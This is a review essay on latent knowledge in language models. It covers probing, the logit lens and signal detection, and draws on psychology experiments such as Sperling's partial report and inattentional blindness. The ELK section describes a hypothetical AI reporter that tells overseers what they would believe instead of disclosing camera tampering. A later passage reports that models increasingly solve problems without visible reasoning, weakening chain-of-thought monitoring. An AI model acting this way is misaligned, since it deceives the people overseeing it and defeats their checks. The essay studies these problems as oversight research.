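# Eliciting what language models represent but fail to report

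## Representation, report and how to measure the gap between them

A language model can hold information in its internal states that its answers leave out. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple", continued with filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", and then asked for KEY1. One of the models mostly gave the wrong word, but a simple classifier could often recover the right word from the same internal state that led to the wrong answer.

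A model represents a property when its internal states carry information about that property, whether or not any output shows it. A report is the model's answer to a question, given in free text or by choosing an option. Latent knowledge is information that the model represents but does not express in its ordinary answers. People who build and test AI systems judge a model largely by its reports, so if those reports are incomplete, the model may have detected a fault in a program, or a sign that it is being tested, without their knowing.

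Psychologists have worked on the human version of this problem for more than sixty years. People who see a grid of letters for a fraction of a second can name only a few of them, and people busy with one task can miss a plainly visible object. In both cases the experimenter wants to know whether people failed to perceive something or only failed to report it. Much of the logic of the tests on language models comes from experiments designed to answer this question, but applying those experiments to a model requires some idea of what its internal states are.

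### How a transformer handles a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes what happens next in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest version of GPT-2 turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes it through 48 layers. Each layer returns another vector of the same length.

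Each layer adds to the vector it receives. If the input is x, the output is x + f(x), where f is the function the layer learns in training. Researchers call the running total across layers the residual stream. What an early layer adds therefore tends to stay available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At the last word of the question about KEY1, for example, it can pick out the position of "apple" and bring over information about that word. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In models of this kind, a position cannot draw on anything that comes after it, so the software can compute the attention data for each position once and cache them for reuse as the text grows. This restriction is useful to experimenters because a question that comes after a passage cannot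 change how the model encoded the passage, only what later positions retrieve.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The readout is the whole series of steps from internal states to answer.

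Many tests have two candidate answers, such as "Yes" and "No". The logit margin is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at a margin of 2 the odds are about 7 to 1. Two models can therefore both answer "No" even though one came much closer to answering "Yes", a difference that is visible in the margin but not in the answer.

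### Probes and lenses

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal states without changing the model. They run the model on many prompts whose correct answers they know, save the vector h from some layer and position, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Then they test the probe on prompts they did not use for fitting. This probe is linear because it only takes a weighted sum. Researchers hope that such a simple classifier can find only information that the model already represents in an accessible form.

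In the KEY1 experiment, the answer came from about fifty candidate words, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. Karim and colleagues looked at trials where Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong candidate after 256 tokens of filler. Probes scored 2% on the input vectors, 8% halfway through the model, and 74% on the final layer. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer score fell to 39%.

Such numbers need controls, because a classifier can learn the task from its own training data. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the more basic point that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the states that follow, so those states cannot hold knowledge that is new relative to the input. A strong enough decoder could work out the answer itself from a state that merely preserved the prompt. A probing result therefore has to show that the model has put the information into a more usable form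 than the prompt did.

Probes also need labels, as teaching material from Bau Lab points out, but the logit lens does not. The lens takes the vector at a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final conversion to produce a ranked list of words. In GPT-2, these lists often start as nonsense, become rough guesses, and settle near the final answer well before the last layer. But nostalgebraist tried a text that repeats a phrase about what people mean by "plasma", and the correct next word, "plasma", reached the top only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some trace of the word all along to copy it, so an empty result from the lens does not show that the information is absent.

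Later tools refine the idea. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the conversion, and the Jacobian lens picks out the part of a state that the model is ready to put into words.

### Encoded, decodable, used and reported

Papers on this subject often conflate four claims. A model's internal state encodes a property if the state varies systematically with that property. An outsider can decode the property if some procedure can predict it from the state on new cases. The model uses the information if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the information changes what the model does. The model reports the information if it states it in its output when asked.

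A linear probe can fail to find a property that the model's state encodes, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. For example, a property might hold exactly when two numbers in the state have the same sign. The state then determines the property, but no single weighted sum can classify every case correctly.

The more common mistake is to infer that a model uses information because it can be decoded. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise the object. The usual remedy in language models is to remove the information and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient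 for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the best-known version, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They repeatedly found the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, deleted them from the model's state, and measured the damage to its behaviour. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

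Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use and largely miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' vectors, but swapping in vectors from another image no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the prediction, even though probes found little count information there.

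Interventions are also an imperfect test of whether a model uses a property. An intervention that removes a property should remove all of it and nothing else, a standard that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws from earlier work. This standard is hard to meet. Hu and colleagues add that when researchers disable some of a model's attention components, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect may understate how much the model normally relies on the disabled ones.

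A model may also act on information without reporting it, and its report may draw on something other than what the probe found. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar, who located the direction a probe uses to read whether an answer is accurate and the direction behind the confidence the model states. The two were nearly at right angles, so moving along one produces almost no movement along the other.

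Some gap between a model's internal states and its reports is inevitable and, by itself, of little interest. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of background objects not mentioned in the question, and one word could not convey all of that. The gap is puzzling when someone asks about the property itself and the model answers wrongly or denies that anything was there.

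Even then, identifying where the information was lost takes care. Karim and colleagues define routing efficiency as the ratio of the information about the correct word in the model's choice to the information about it available in the final state. They call the information in the choice "used", though in the terms above it is closer to "reported". A low ratio shows that the choice leaves out something the state contains, but not that the readout lost it, because the readout turns the state into scores and the information could have been lost later, when a word was chosen from those scores.

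Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, make this exact. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final state, S the scores of the candidates and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and no step can add information about Z, so the remaining uncertainty H can only stay level or grow:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

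In their counterexample, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the state equals Z, and the two scores are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the state is right every time the model is wrong. Yet Z can also be recovered exactly from the second score, so the readout loses no information about Z until the final step, when it picks the larger score.

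The same doubt applies to the 74% in the KEY1 experiment. The probe read the last layer, one step from the scores, and the researchers trained it on the trials that the model got wrong, so it may partly have learned to correct a consistent mistake. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes the fairer comparison, between a probe and the model's scores or margin.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

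In all these experiments the researcher knows the right answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the harder problem, where nobody does, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor would presumably have to work out that the camera was going to be tampered with. The task is to train the system to report the tampering.

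An obvious approach is to attach a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation. People train it on questions they can answer confidently and hope it will also answer honestly when they can't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers to the training questions, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. If people mislabel some of the examples, the simulator fits the data better. The two reporters' answers differ only when a plan fools the people watching, which is when those people need an honest answer.

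Translating the predictor's representations into human concepts may be hard in itself. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag, while the predictor might track what occupies each point in space. The conversion is easy in that example, but it may not always be. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty ontology identification and treat it as a crucial part of the problem.

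The worry about the simulator also applies to probes. A probe trained on human judgements could track what a person would say instead of what the model has computed, and nobody could tell the difference on easy cases. Success in the KEY1 experiment, where the answer is in the prompt, is therefore evidence that a method can find latent information, but much weaker evidence that the method would work where people cannot check its results.

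For a while, developers could get around part of this problem by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. According to an account of the report in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not need to write out its working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, so it will probably keep growing.

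### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers can also look for the gap in a model's answers, without examining its internal states. Suppose someone asks a model, over many trials, whether a certain item was in a passage, and it nearly always says "no". The model may have no evidence of the item, or it may have some evidence but need more before it says "yes". Unlike the percentage of correct answers, signal detection theory can distinguish these two cases if its assumptions hold.

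The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer a single quantity of evidence. This quantity follows one bell curve across trials without the item and a second, centred higher, across trials with it. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

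Two observed rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers when the item was there, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of "yes" answers when it was not. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1, the formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

A hypothetical observer says "yes" on 30% of the trials with the item and 5% of the trials without it. Since z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is about 1.12 and c is about 1.08. This d′ reflects a fair amount of evidence about whether the item is present, although a casual reader of the answers would conclude from the 70% miss rate that the item usually goes undetected.

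In a two-alternative forced choice, the same observer, who usually says "no", sees two passages and must pick the one that contains the item. The observer no longer needs a threshold and can pick whichever passage gives more evidence. The difference in evidence between the two passages has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The expected share of correct choices is therefore the area of the standard bell curve below d′/√2, or about 79%.

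Not all of that improvement comes from setting caution aside. If the item is present on half of the trials, the observer's yes-or-no answers are right 62.5% of the time. With a neutral threshold they would be right about 71% of the time, and the rest of the rise to 79% comes from having two passages to compare. A forced-choice score near 79% is therefore what the yes-or-no answers already predict, and it calls for no further store of hidden knowledge. A score well above that would be much more interesting. (The prediction also assumes that the observer has no preference for whichever passage comes first, which one has to check in language models.)

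Models with similar accuracy can fall at opposite ends of the scale. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two open models tested on whether to call a software tool. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

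A high criterion can reflect a preference for the word "No" rather than caution about the evidence. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four mainly showed a preference for the word. The other twelve were still reluctant to act after the researchers accounted for that preference.

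The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide (have equal variance). If the evidence on trials with the item were a quarter more spread out than on trials without it, the same rates of 30% and 5% would predict about 73% in the forced choice instead of 79%. A researcher cannot work out the widths from one pair of rates, and an observer who never says "yes" gives no usable estimate, because z(0) is infinite. The researcher can address both problems by measuring at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(FA). If the variances are equal, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. With people, this takes confidence ratings or repeated sessions. With a language model whose scores are open to inspection, a researcher can record the logit margin on every trial and move the threshold afterwards.

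## Partial report and iconic memory in people

For decades before 1960, people who saw a card of letters for an instant insisted that they had seen more letters than they could name. An experimenter cannot check this by asking them to name every letter, because they forget some before they can report them. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, avoided this problem by asking for only part of the card, much as a school exam uses a few questions to estimate how much of a course a student knows. An exam works as long as students don't learn the questions too far ahead, so Sperling waited until the card had gone before telling observers which part to report.

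### Sperling's experiments

Five trained observers looked into a tachistoscope, a box that lights a card for a controlled time. It usually lit each card for 50 milliseconds. The observers wrote their answers on a grid and guessed when they were unsure. Sperling counted a symbol as correct only if it was in the right position.

When observers tried to write down the whole card, they got 4.3 symbols right on average, with individual averages ranging from about 3.8 to 5.2. The number hardly changed between cards of six letters and cards of twelve symbols. Exposure times between 15 milliseconds and half a second made no systematic difference either.

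For the partial report, each card held twelve symbols in three rows of four. As the light went off, a high, middle or low tone told the observer to write only the top, middle or bottom row. Observers got 76% of the row right, or about three symbols of four. They could not know in advance which row to prepare, so Sperling treated the row as a random sample of the card and multiplied by the number of rows:

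0.76 × 4 × 3 ≈ 9.1 symbols available out of 12

The lowest individual estimate was 8.1 symbols, while the best whole report of these cards averaged 4.7. The estimates are for how many symbols an observer had available when the tone sounded, not how many anyone wrote down.

Sperling then moved the tone. For the twelve-symbol cards the results were:

| Test | Symbols correct | Estimated number available |
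|---|---|---|
| Tone 0.05 seconds before the card | 82% | 9.8 |
| Tone as the card went off | 76% | 9.1 |
| Tone 1 second after the card | 38% | 4.6 |
| Whole report | 36% | 4.3 |

The advantage had nearly vanished after a second, and one observer lost most of the extra letters within about a quarter of a second. The printed figures for nine-letter cards conflict. Accuracy starts at 91% and is reported to drop 32 points to 69%, but a 32-point drop would leave 59%. At one second, 69% would mean 6.2 letters were available and 59% would mean 5.3, so it is unclear how much of the advantage was left on those cards.

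What observers saw after the card affected their scores more than how long the card stayed on. When Sperling replaced the dark field after the card with a bright white one, scores fell to about half. In partial reports of nine letters, two of the three observers tested had only about two letters available. A blank white field contains no letters to confuse with the ones on the card, so Sperling concluded that observers were reading from a fading visual image. Observers also said the card still seemed readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after it went off. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later named this brief store iconic memory.

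In another test, the tone signaled whether observers should write only the letters or only the numbers from a card that mixed them. The estimate was just 0.2 symbols above the whole report. Observers did no better when they heard the instruction well before the card appeared, so they may have been unable to pick out symbols by category in so short a time. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the image holds shapes not yet identified as letters or numbers. A partial-report test can miss information that is there if the cue requires people to select it in a way they can't manage.

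### What the estimate depends on

Multiplying the score by three is valid only if the observer cannot predict the tone. Suppose an observer can hold four symbols and knows that the tone will be high. By reading only the top row, the observer scores four out of four, which gives an estimate of twelve even though the observer took in nothing from the other two rows. If the tone is random, an observer who always reads the top row reports four symbols on a third of the trials and none on the rest. The average is 1.33, and multiplying it by three gives four, which is about the ordinary memory span.

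Sperling's observers tried to guess which row would be cued. One reported attending to all rows equally when the tone came early and favouring the top row when the delay exceeded 0.15 seconds. Their errors in the top and bottom rows split 19 to 21 at the short delays and 4 to 26 at the long ones. Such a switch can distort the shape of the decay curve but can't produce an estimate of nine available letters.

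The cue also has to come after the display, because an observer who hears it earlier can attend to one row and ignore the others. The early tone in the table raised the estimate by only 0.7 symbols, which suggests that observers who heard the tone just after the display had almost as many symbols available to report.

Guessing is a small problem here because a lucky guess had to put the right symbol in the right place. Sperling did not correct for guessing, but he calculated that a correction would remove at most about 0.4 symbols. The problem would be serious in a test with two possible answers. An observer who remembered none of 32 items would still be right half the time, and multiplying that success rate by 32 would credit the observer with remembering 16.

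The advantage of partial report might also arise because writing down some letters drives out the memory of the rest, which would make whole reports less accurate merely because they are longer. Sperling checked this with cards of eight letters in two rows, using the tone to signal which row to write first. Observers got 90% of the row signalled right when they had to write only that row, but 69% when they had to write the other row afterwards. Writing the second row can't interfere with letters already written, so observers must have done something different before they began to write, presumably because they knew they would need both rows.

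### Later experiments with late cues

Sperling's advantage disappeared within about a second. *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme, 2003) found that a late cue could help for longer. People saw a display of rectangles, then a blank interval of 1.6 seconds, then a second display in which one rectangle might have a new orientation. A cue to the location of the possible change improved detection throughout the interval, but did not help once the second display had appeared. When the experimenters cued the wrong rectangle and then the right one, people did as well as with a single cue, so attending to one item had not erased the others.

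Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, put numbers on the effect. Ten people, after a three-hour practice session, saw between 4 and 32 rectangles for a quarter of a second. A cue picked out one rectangle, and they had to say whether its orientation was different in a second display. The cue came 10 milliseconds after the first display, one second after it, or just after the second display had appeared. The estimate of capacity K corrects for guessing:

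K = N × (hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1)

N is the number of rectangles, and a correct rejection is a correct answer of "no change". To see why the formula works, suppose a person remembers a fraction m of the rectangles and, when tested on one they don't remember, answers "change" on a fraction g of trials. The hit rate is then m + (1 − m)g, and the correct rejection rate is m + (1 − m)(1 − g). They add up to 1 + m, so g drops out and K is N × m. The formula treats memory as all or nothing, unlike signal detection theory, which treats evidence as graded. If memory is graded, K also depends on the criterion for answering "change", and the estimates may be somewhat low because Sligte and colleagues encouraged people to report a change only when certain.

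With the earliest cue and white rectangles on black, people were nearly perfect even with 32 rectangles. With the cue at one second, they could report over ten more rectangles than the four or so they managed when the cue came after the second display. A masking flash of plain light removed the benefit of a strong after-image for the earliest cue but did not affect performance with the cue at one second. A mask of new rectangles in the same places eliminated the advantage of the one-second cue. Sligte and colleagues therefore proposed a "fragile" memory between iconic memory and the durable store of about four items. In a further experiment with 20 people, this memory lasted at least four seconds.

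One objection is that people grouped the rectangles into larger figures. Sligte and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rotating every uncued rectangle between displays, but the rotation may itself have lowered performance when the cue came last. In a control experiment, the rotation accounted for about 20% of the difference. Late cues also roughly doubled capacity for letters, numbers and astrological symbols, which are hard to group. It is less certain whether the extra items need a separate memory store. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* notes that researchers widely assume such gains arise within ordinary visual working memory. On either account, people held information that they would have failed to report without the cue.

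All these displays contained more than people can hold in mind. In 2013 Sergent and colleagues tested a late cue with a single object, a faint striped patch that people often missed. Drawing attention to the patch's location up to 400 milliseconds after it had disappeared improved people's detection sensitivity (d′) and their judgements of its orientation. People also rated the patch as more visible.

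The gain might have come from remembering the patch more accurately or from noticing it more often. To separate these, Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, had 17 people rotate a second patch until it matched the first. A person who has no idea of the angle makes errors of every size equally often, while a person who saw the patch makes errors that cluster around zero. The distribution of errors is then a mixture:

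p(error) = P(guess) × flat distribution + (1 − P(guess)) × bell-shaped distribution

Without a cue, people guessed on about 45% of trials. A cue on the correct side, 100 or 400 milliseconds after the patch, led to fewer guesses than a cue on the wrong side, but had no significant effect on the width of the bell. Thibault and colleagues conclude that the cue brought into awareness patches that people would otherwise have missed. That is the natural reading when there is only one object to remember, although a memory that sometimes disappears all at once would produce the same pattern.

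The newest of these experiments uses a late cue based on meaning. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed a word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that masked it. About a fifth of a second later, people heard a word that was either related to it ("porcupine" after "hedgehog") or unrelated. Because a related word hints at the answer, the experimenters used the unrelated trials to estimate how often people guessed a word from the cue alone, and subtracted that rate. In the first experiment, with 15 people, related cues helped people name all but the most briefly shown words after this correction, and improved detection of words shown for longer. The cues did not help people say whether the word was in capitals.

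If people had caught a few letters and worked out the rest from the cue, they should have known whether the word was in upper or lower case as well as usual. When they named the word correctly, they also got its case right 92.9% of the time after an unrelated cue, but 86.3% of the time after a related one. The effect looks real but small, since words recovered through the cue made up about 15% of those named correctly after a related cue, assuming people were at chance on the case of recovered words and 92.9% accurate on the rest.

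### Do people experience more than they can access?

Philosophers disagree about whether the observer in Sperling's experiment consciously sees most of the letters. Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that information about those letters survives until the tone. Ned Block holds that people experience more than they can access, where accessing something means having it available for reasoning and report. He thinks they experience all or almost all of the letters at once, and "not just as blurry or vague letters", but can access only about four.

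Phillips (2011), in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, sets out the steps this argument depends on. An observer who names three letters from the top row after a high tone has consciously seen them, and would have seen them even if the tone had been low. The same goes for the other rows, so the observer sees about nine letters on every trial. Phillips accepts that people see what they report, but denies that we can assume their experience would have been the same with a different tone.

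That may sound odd, since the card has gone before the tone begins. But later events often change how people see earlier ones. When two dots on a screen meet and move apart, a sound is more likely to make them appear to bounce off each other, even if it comes 150 milliseconds after they meet. In one masking experiment, a picture did most to obscure a tilted line when it appeared about 600 milliseconds after the line. If an experience takes a few hundred milliseconds to settle, the tone could help determine which letters the observer sees as particular letters. Observers would then see only four or five distinct letters on any trial, and the sum of nine would combine experiences that never occurred together. (The objection does not apply to the way a language model encodes a passage that comes before the question.)

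The timing fits most of Sperling's curve. Phillips takes 300 milliseconds as the longest delay at which the tone helps, whereas Sperling wrote that the surplus ran out between half a second and a second. Thibault and colleagues' late cue still worked at 400 milliseconds, though the effect was only about a third as large as at 100. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* extends the finding to sounds, the kind of cue Sperling used. These targets were barely visible, however, whereas Sperling's letters were clear. The experiments make Phillips's account a serious possibility and weaken any argument that assumes a late cue cannot affect experience, but they don't establish that the tone changed what Sperling's observers saw.

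A defender of Block can reply that people do see all the letters and forget most of them almost at once. Phillips answers that the defender then has to show that this account is better than Phillips's, since both fit the scores. The most relevant evidence comes from masking experiments by Lachter and colleagues (2000), in which people who had to respond within about half a second detected a masked disc better than people who took their time. This looks like rapid forgetting, but the quick responses may have been automatic, and Lachter and colleagues left open whether people had consciously seen the disc.

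Block also relies on observers' reports that they saw all the letters. Many also feel that the letters they named had been there in full from the start. Phillips points out that a person can see twelve letter-like shapes without seeing each one as an A or a B, and that few observers will draw this distinction in their descriptions. Observers also saw the letters they named in detail, however much they saw of the others.

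Some researchers, including Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher, go further and hold that people see the gist of a scene plus a few details. Sid Kouider and Vincent de Gardelle propose that people have partial information about the letters they do not report and fill in the rest with what they expect. In 2009 de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider tested this by adding letter-like shapes to the rows that observers did not have to report. Observers still felt they had seen only letters. This considerably weakens the appeal to testimony, because people were confident about details that were not there, but it does not show that they had no detailed experience of the real letters.

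The experiments with rectangles give Block better evidence, because a cue that arrives one to four seconds late can hardly have shaped the original experience. Phillips replies that people in these experiments only had to say whether a rectangle had changed, whereas Sperling's observers had to name letters. People can often answer questions about change correctly from memories they are not aware of. In a study by Voss and colleagues (2008), recognition of kaleidoscope patterns improved, to over 80% correct, when a second task had distracted people as they studied the patterns. People might likewise see a rectangle as changed without ever having consciously seen its first orientation. Sligte and colleagues told people to report a change only if they were certain, which makes blind guessing an unlikely explanation. But an unconscious memory can also make a person feel certain, so the instruction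 doesn't rule out Phillips's explanation.

Stazicker, in *Partial Report is the Wrong Paradigm* (2018), objects to the method as a whole. A partial report is evidence that someone is conscious of information only where that person has accessed it. Changing the cue only changes which row is accessed, so no number of trials can show consciousness without access. Block's side can appeal again to the exam, where a student who answers a random sample of questions well probably knew the answers to the others too. This works for knowledge because asking a question doesn't give the student the answer, but Block and Phillips disagree about whether a tone can likewise leave experience unchanged.

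## Inattentional blindness and blindsight: what people detect but deny noticing

Sperling's observers knew that letters would appear and that someone would ask about them. In studies of inattentional blindness, something unexpected appears in plain view while people are busy with a task, and the experimenter asks afterwards whether they noticed it. Many say no. That answer is itself a report and may leave out something the person detected, although most researchers have taken it to mean that the person saw nothing.

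### The classic experiments

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock developed the simplest test of inattentional blindness in the 1990s. Observers briefly see a large cross and say which of its arms is longer. On the fourth trial, another object appears with the cross, and the experimenter asks whether they saw anything else. They then do one trial knowing that something extra might appear, and a final one in which they ignore the cross and look for the object. The amount of inattentional blindness is the share of observers who notice the object on the final trial minus the share who noticed it on the fourth.

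*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) summarises results on inattentional blindness. About 25% of people missed an unexpected object off to one side when they were looking at a cross, but about 75% missed it when the cross was off to one side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking. People usually noticed their own name but tended to miss it if one letter was different. The visual system has to process the letters to tell a name from a one-letter variant, so it must analyse some unexpected items in considerable detail before people notice them.

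Simons and Chabris wanted to know whether people would also miss something that lasted several seconds. Their 192 observers watched a 75-second film in which three players in white and three in black passed basketballs, and counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman in a gorilla costume or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game for five seconds. She was missed by 46% of observers: 33% when everyone was filmed together on the same set and 58% when the film overlaid transparent recordings. Only 27% of those counting the white team's passes noticed the gorilla, compared with 58% of those counting the black team's. The gorilla was black, so observers counting the white team's passes may have missed it because they were ignoring dark figures.

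Experts also miss things they are not looking for. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest scans, each containing 100 to 500 images. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so the radiologists may have filtered it out much as the people counting white shirts did. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* lists five radiology studies of this kind, some of which used findings that, unlike a gorilla, could matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

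Eye tracking showed that 12 of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked at it, but it couldn't show what they perceived. For that, Drew and colleagues relied on three yes/no questions, the last of which was whether the radiologist had seen a gorilla.

### What a surprise question leaves open

A person who says "no" may have perceived nothing, but the question also leaves people to decide how much evidence justifies a "yes". In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why people might require strong evidence. They may doubt what they glimpsed, or doubt that it counts as unusual. They may also worry that they will have to describe it and won't be able to, or that a "yes" would suggest they weren't concentrating on the task.

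To measure people's criterion, an experimenter needs a false-alarm rate, which comes from asking the same question of people who were shown nothing unusual. None of the 16 conditions in the gorilla study included such people. The experimenter also can't collect many trials from one person, because after the first question the next item is no longer a surprise.

Asking more questions does not solve the problem. Simons and Chabris asked four, and the last was whether the observer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who failed to mention the event at the first question reported it at a later one. The others may have seen nothing. But all four were yes/no questions, so a strict criterion for saying yes would affect every answer, and people may not like to take back an answer they have just given.

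A third possibility is that people saw the item but forgot it before anyone asked, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe called inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris argue against this by citing an earlier experiment by Becklen and Cervone (1983), who showed people a film in which a woman with an umbrella crosses the screen. When the film ran to the end, 35% of people reported her, and when it stopped just after she left, 33% did. If people had been forgetting her, more should have reported her when asked sooner. Only 7% reported her when the film stopped with her halfway across the screen, but those people also had less time to notice her.

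These results rule out slow forgetting. Simons and Chabris add that any forgetting would have to be too fast to separate from perception. That may be too strong, since most of the letters in Sperling's experiments became unavailable within about a second.

### Forced choices after a "no"

The next step is to have people who said "no" guess something about the item. Several small studies did this before Nartker and colleagues, but a 2022 meta-analysis found that the apparent effects disappeared after correction for publication bias, and called for large preregistered experiments.

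*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, published in its final version in eLife in 2025, reports five experiments. Ian Phillips, who wrote the reply to Block on Sperling's experiment, is a co-author. About 25,000 people took part online, and 19,039 remained in the analysis after exclusions, mostly for poor performance on the main task or incomplete data.

The first three experiments used the cross task. On the fourth trial, a line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. People first answered the standard question of whether they had noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been an extra line and made them choose its side or its colour, guessing if necessary.

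In the last two experiments, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle. During the final 17-second trial, a circle or triangle crossed the display from top to bottom or bottom to top, staying in view for five seconds. Afterwards people had to choose its colour, its shape and its side. The results for those who had denied noticing anything were:

| Unexpected item | People shown it | Said "no" | Correct choices among those who said "no" |
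|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red line | 374 | 107 | Side 63.6% |
| 2. Red or blue line | 844 | 234 | Colour 58.5% |
| 3. Red line, with confidence ratings | 5,296 | 1,634 | Side 55.8% |
| 4. Black or white moving shape | 977 | 560 | Colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% |
| 5. Orange or green moving shape | 8,069 | 2,339 | Colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% |

As a group, people who said "no" could identify the side and colour of a brief line, and the colour and shape of a moving object, more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They could not identify which side the moving object was on, which is surprising if they had faintly glimpsed it, because it stayed on the same side throughout.

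The 65.4% for colour in the fourth experiment is misleading. People counting the bounces of black squares were much more likely to notice a black shape than a white one, and the reverse held for people counting white squares. Someone who noticed nothing could therefore reason that the shape was probably the colour they weren't counting. Among people who had seen no extra shape at all, about 80% guessed that colour. People can thus beat chance on a forced choice by reasoning from the fact that they noticed nothing, even if they have no trace of the item itself.

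The fifth experiment removed most of this problem by having everyone count white squares and making the shape orange or green. Sensitivity to colour (d′) fell from 0.82 to 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.23. For shape it was 0.23. With 10,830 participants in all, this is the largest of the experiments and the best evidence on moving displays. (Nartker and colleagues also presented it on its own, as *Sensitivity to highly salient features in dynamic inattentional blindness* (2024), so the two publications contain one result.)

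### The criterion for saying "yes"

In the second, fourth and fifth experiments, some people were shown no unexpected item but answered the same questions, which supplied the missing false-alarm rate. Because each person contributes only one critical trial, Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from a single observer, which they call a "super subject". The results therefore describe groups, and can't show that any particular person who said "no" had perceived the item.

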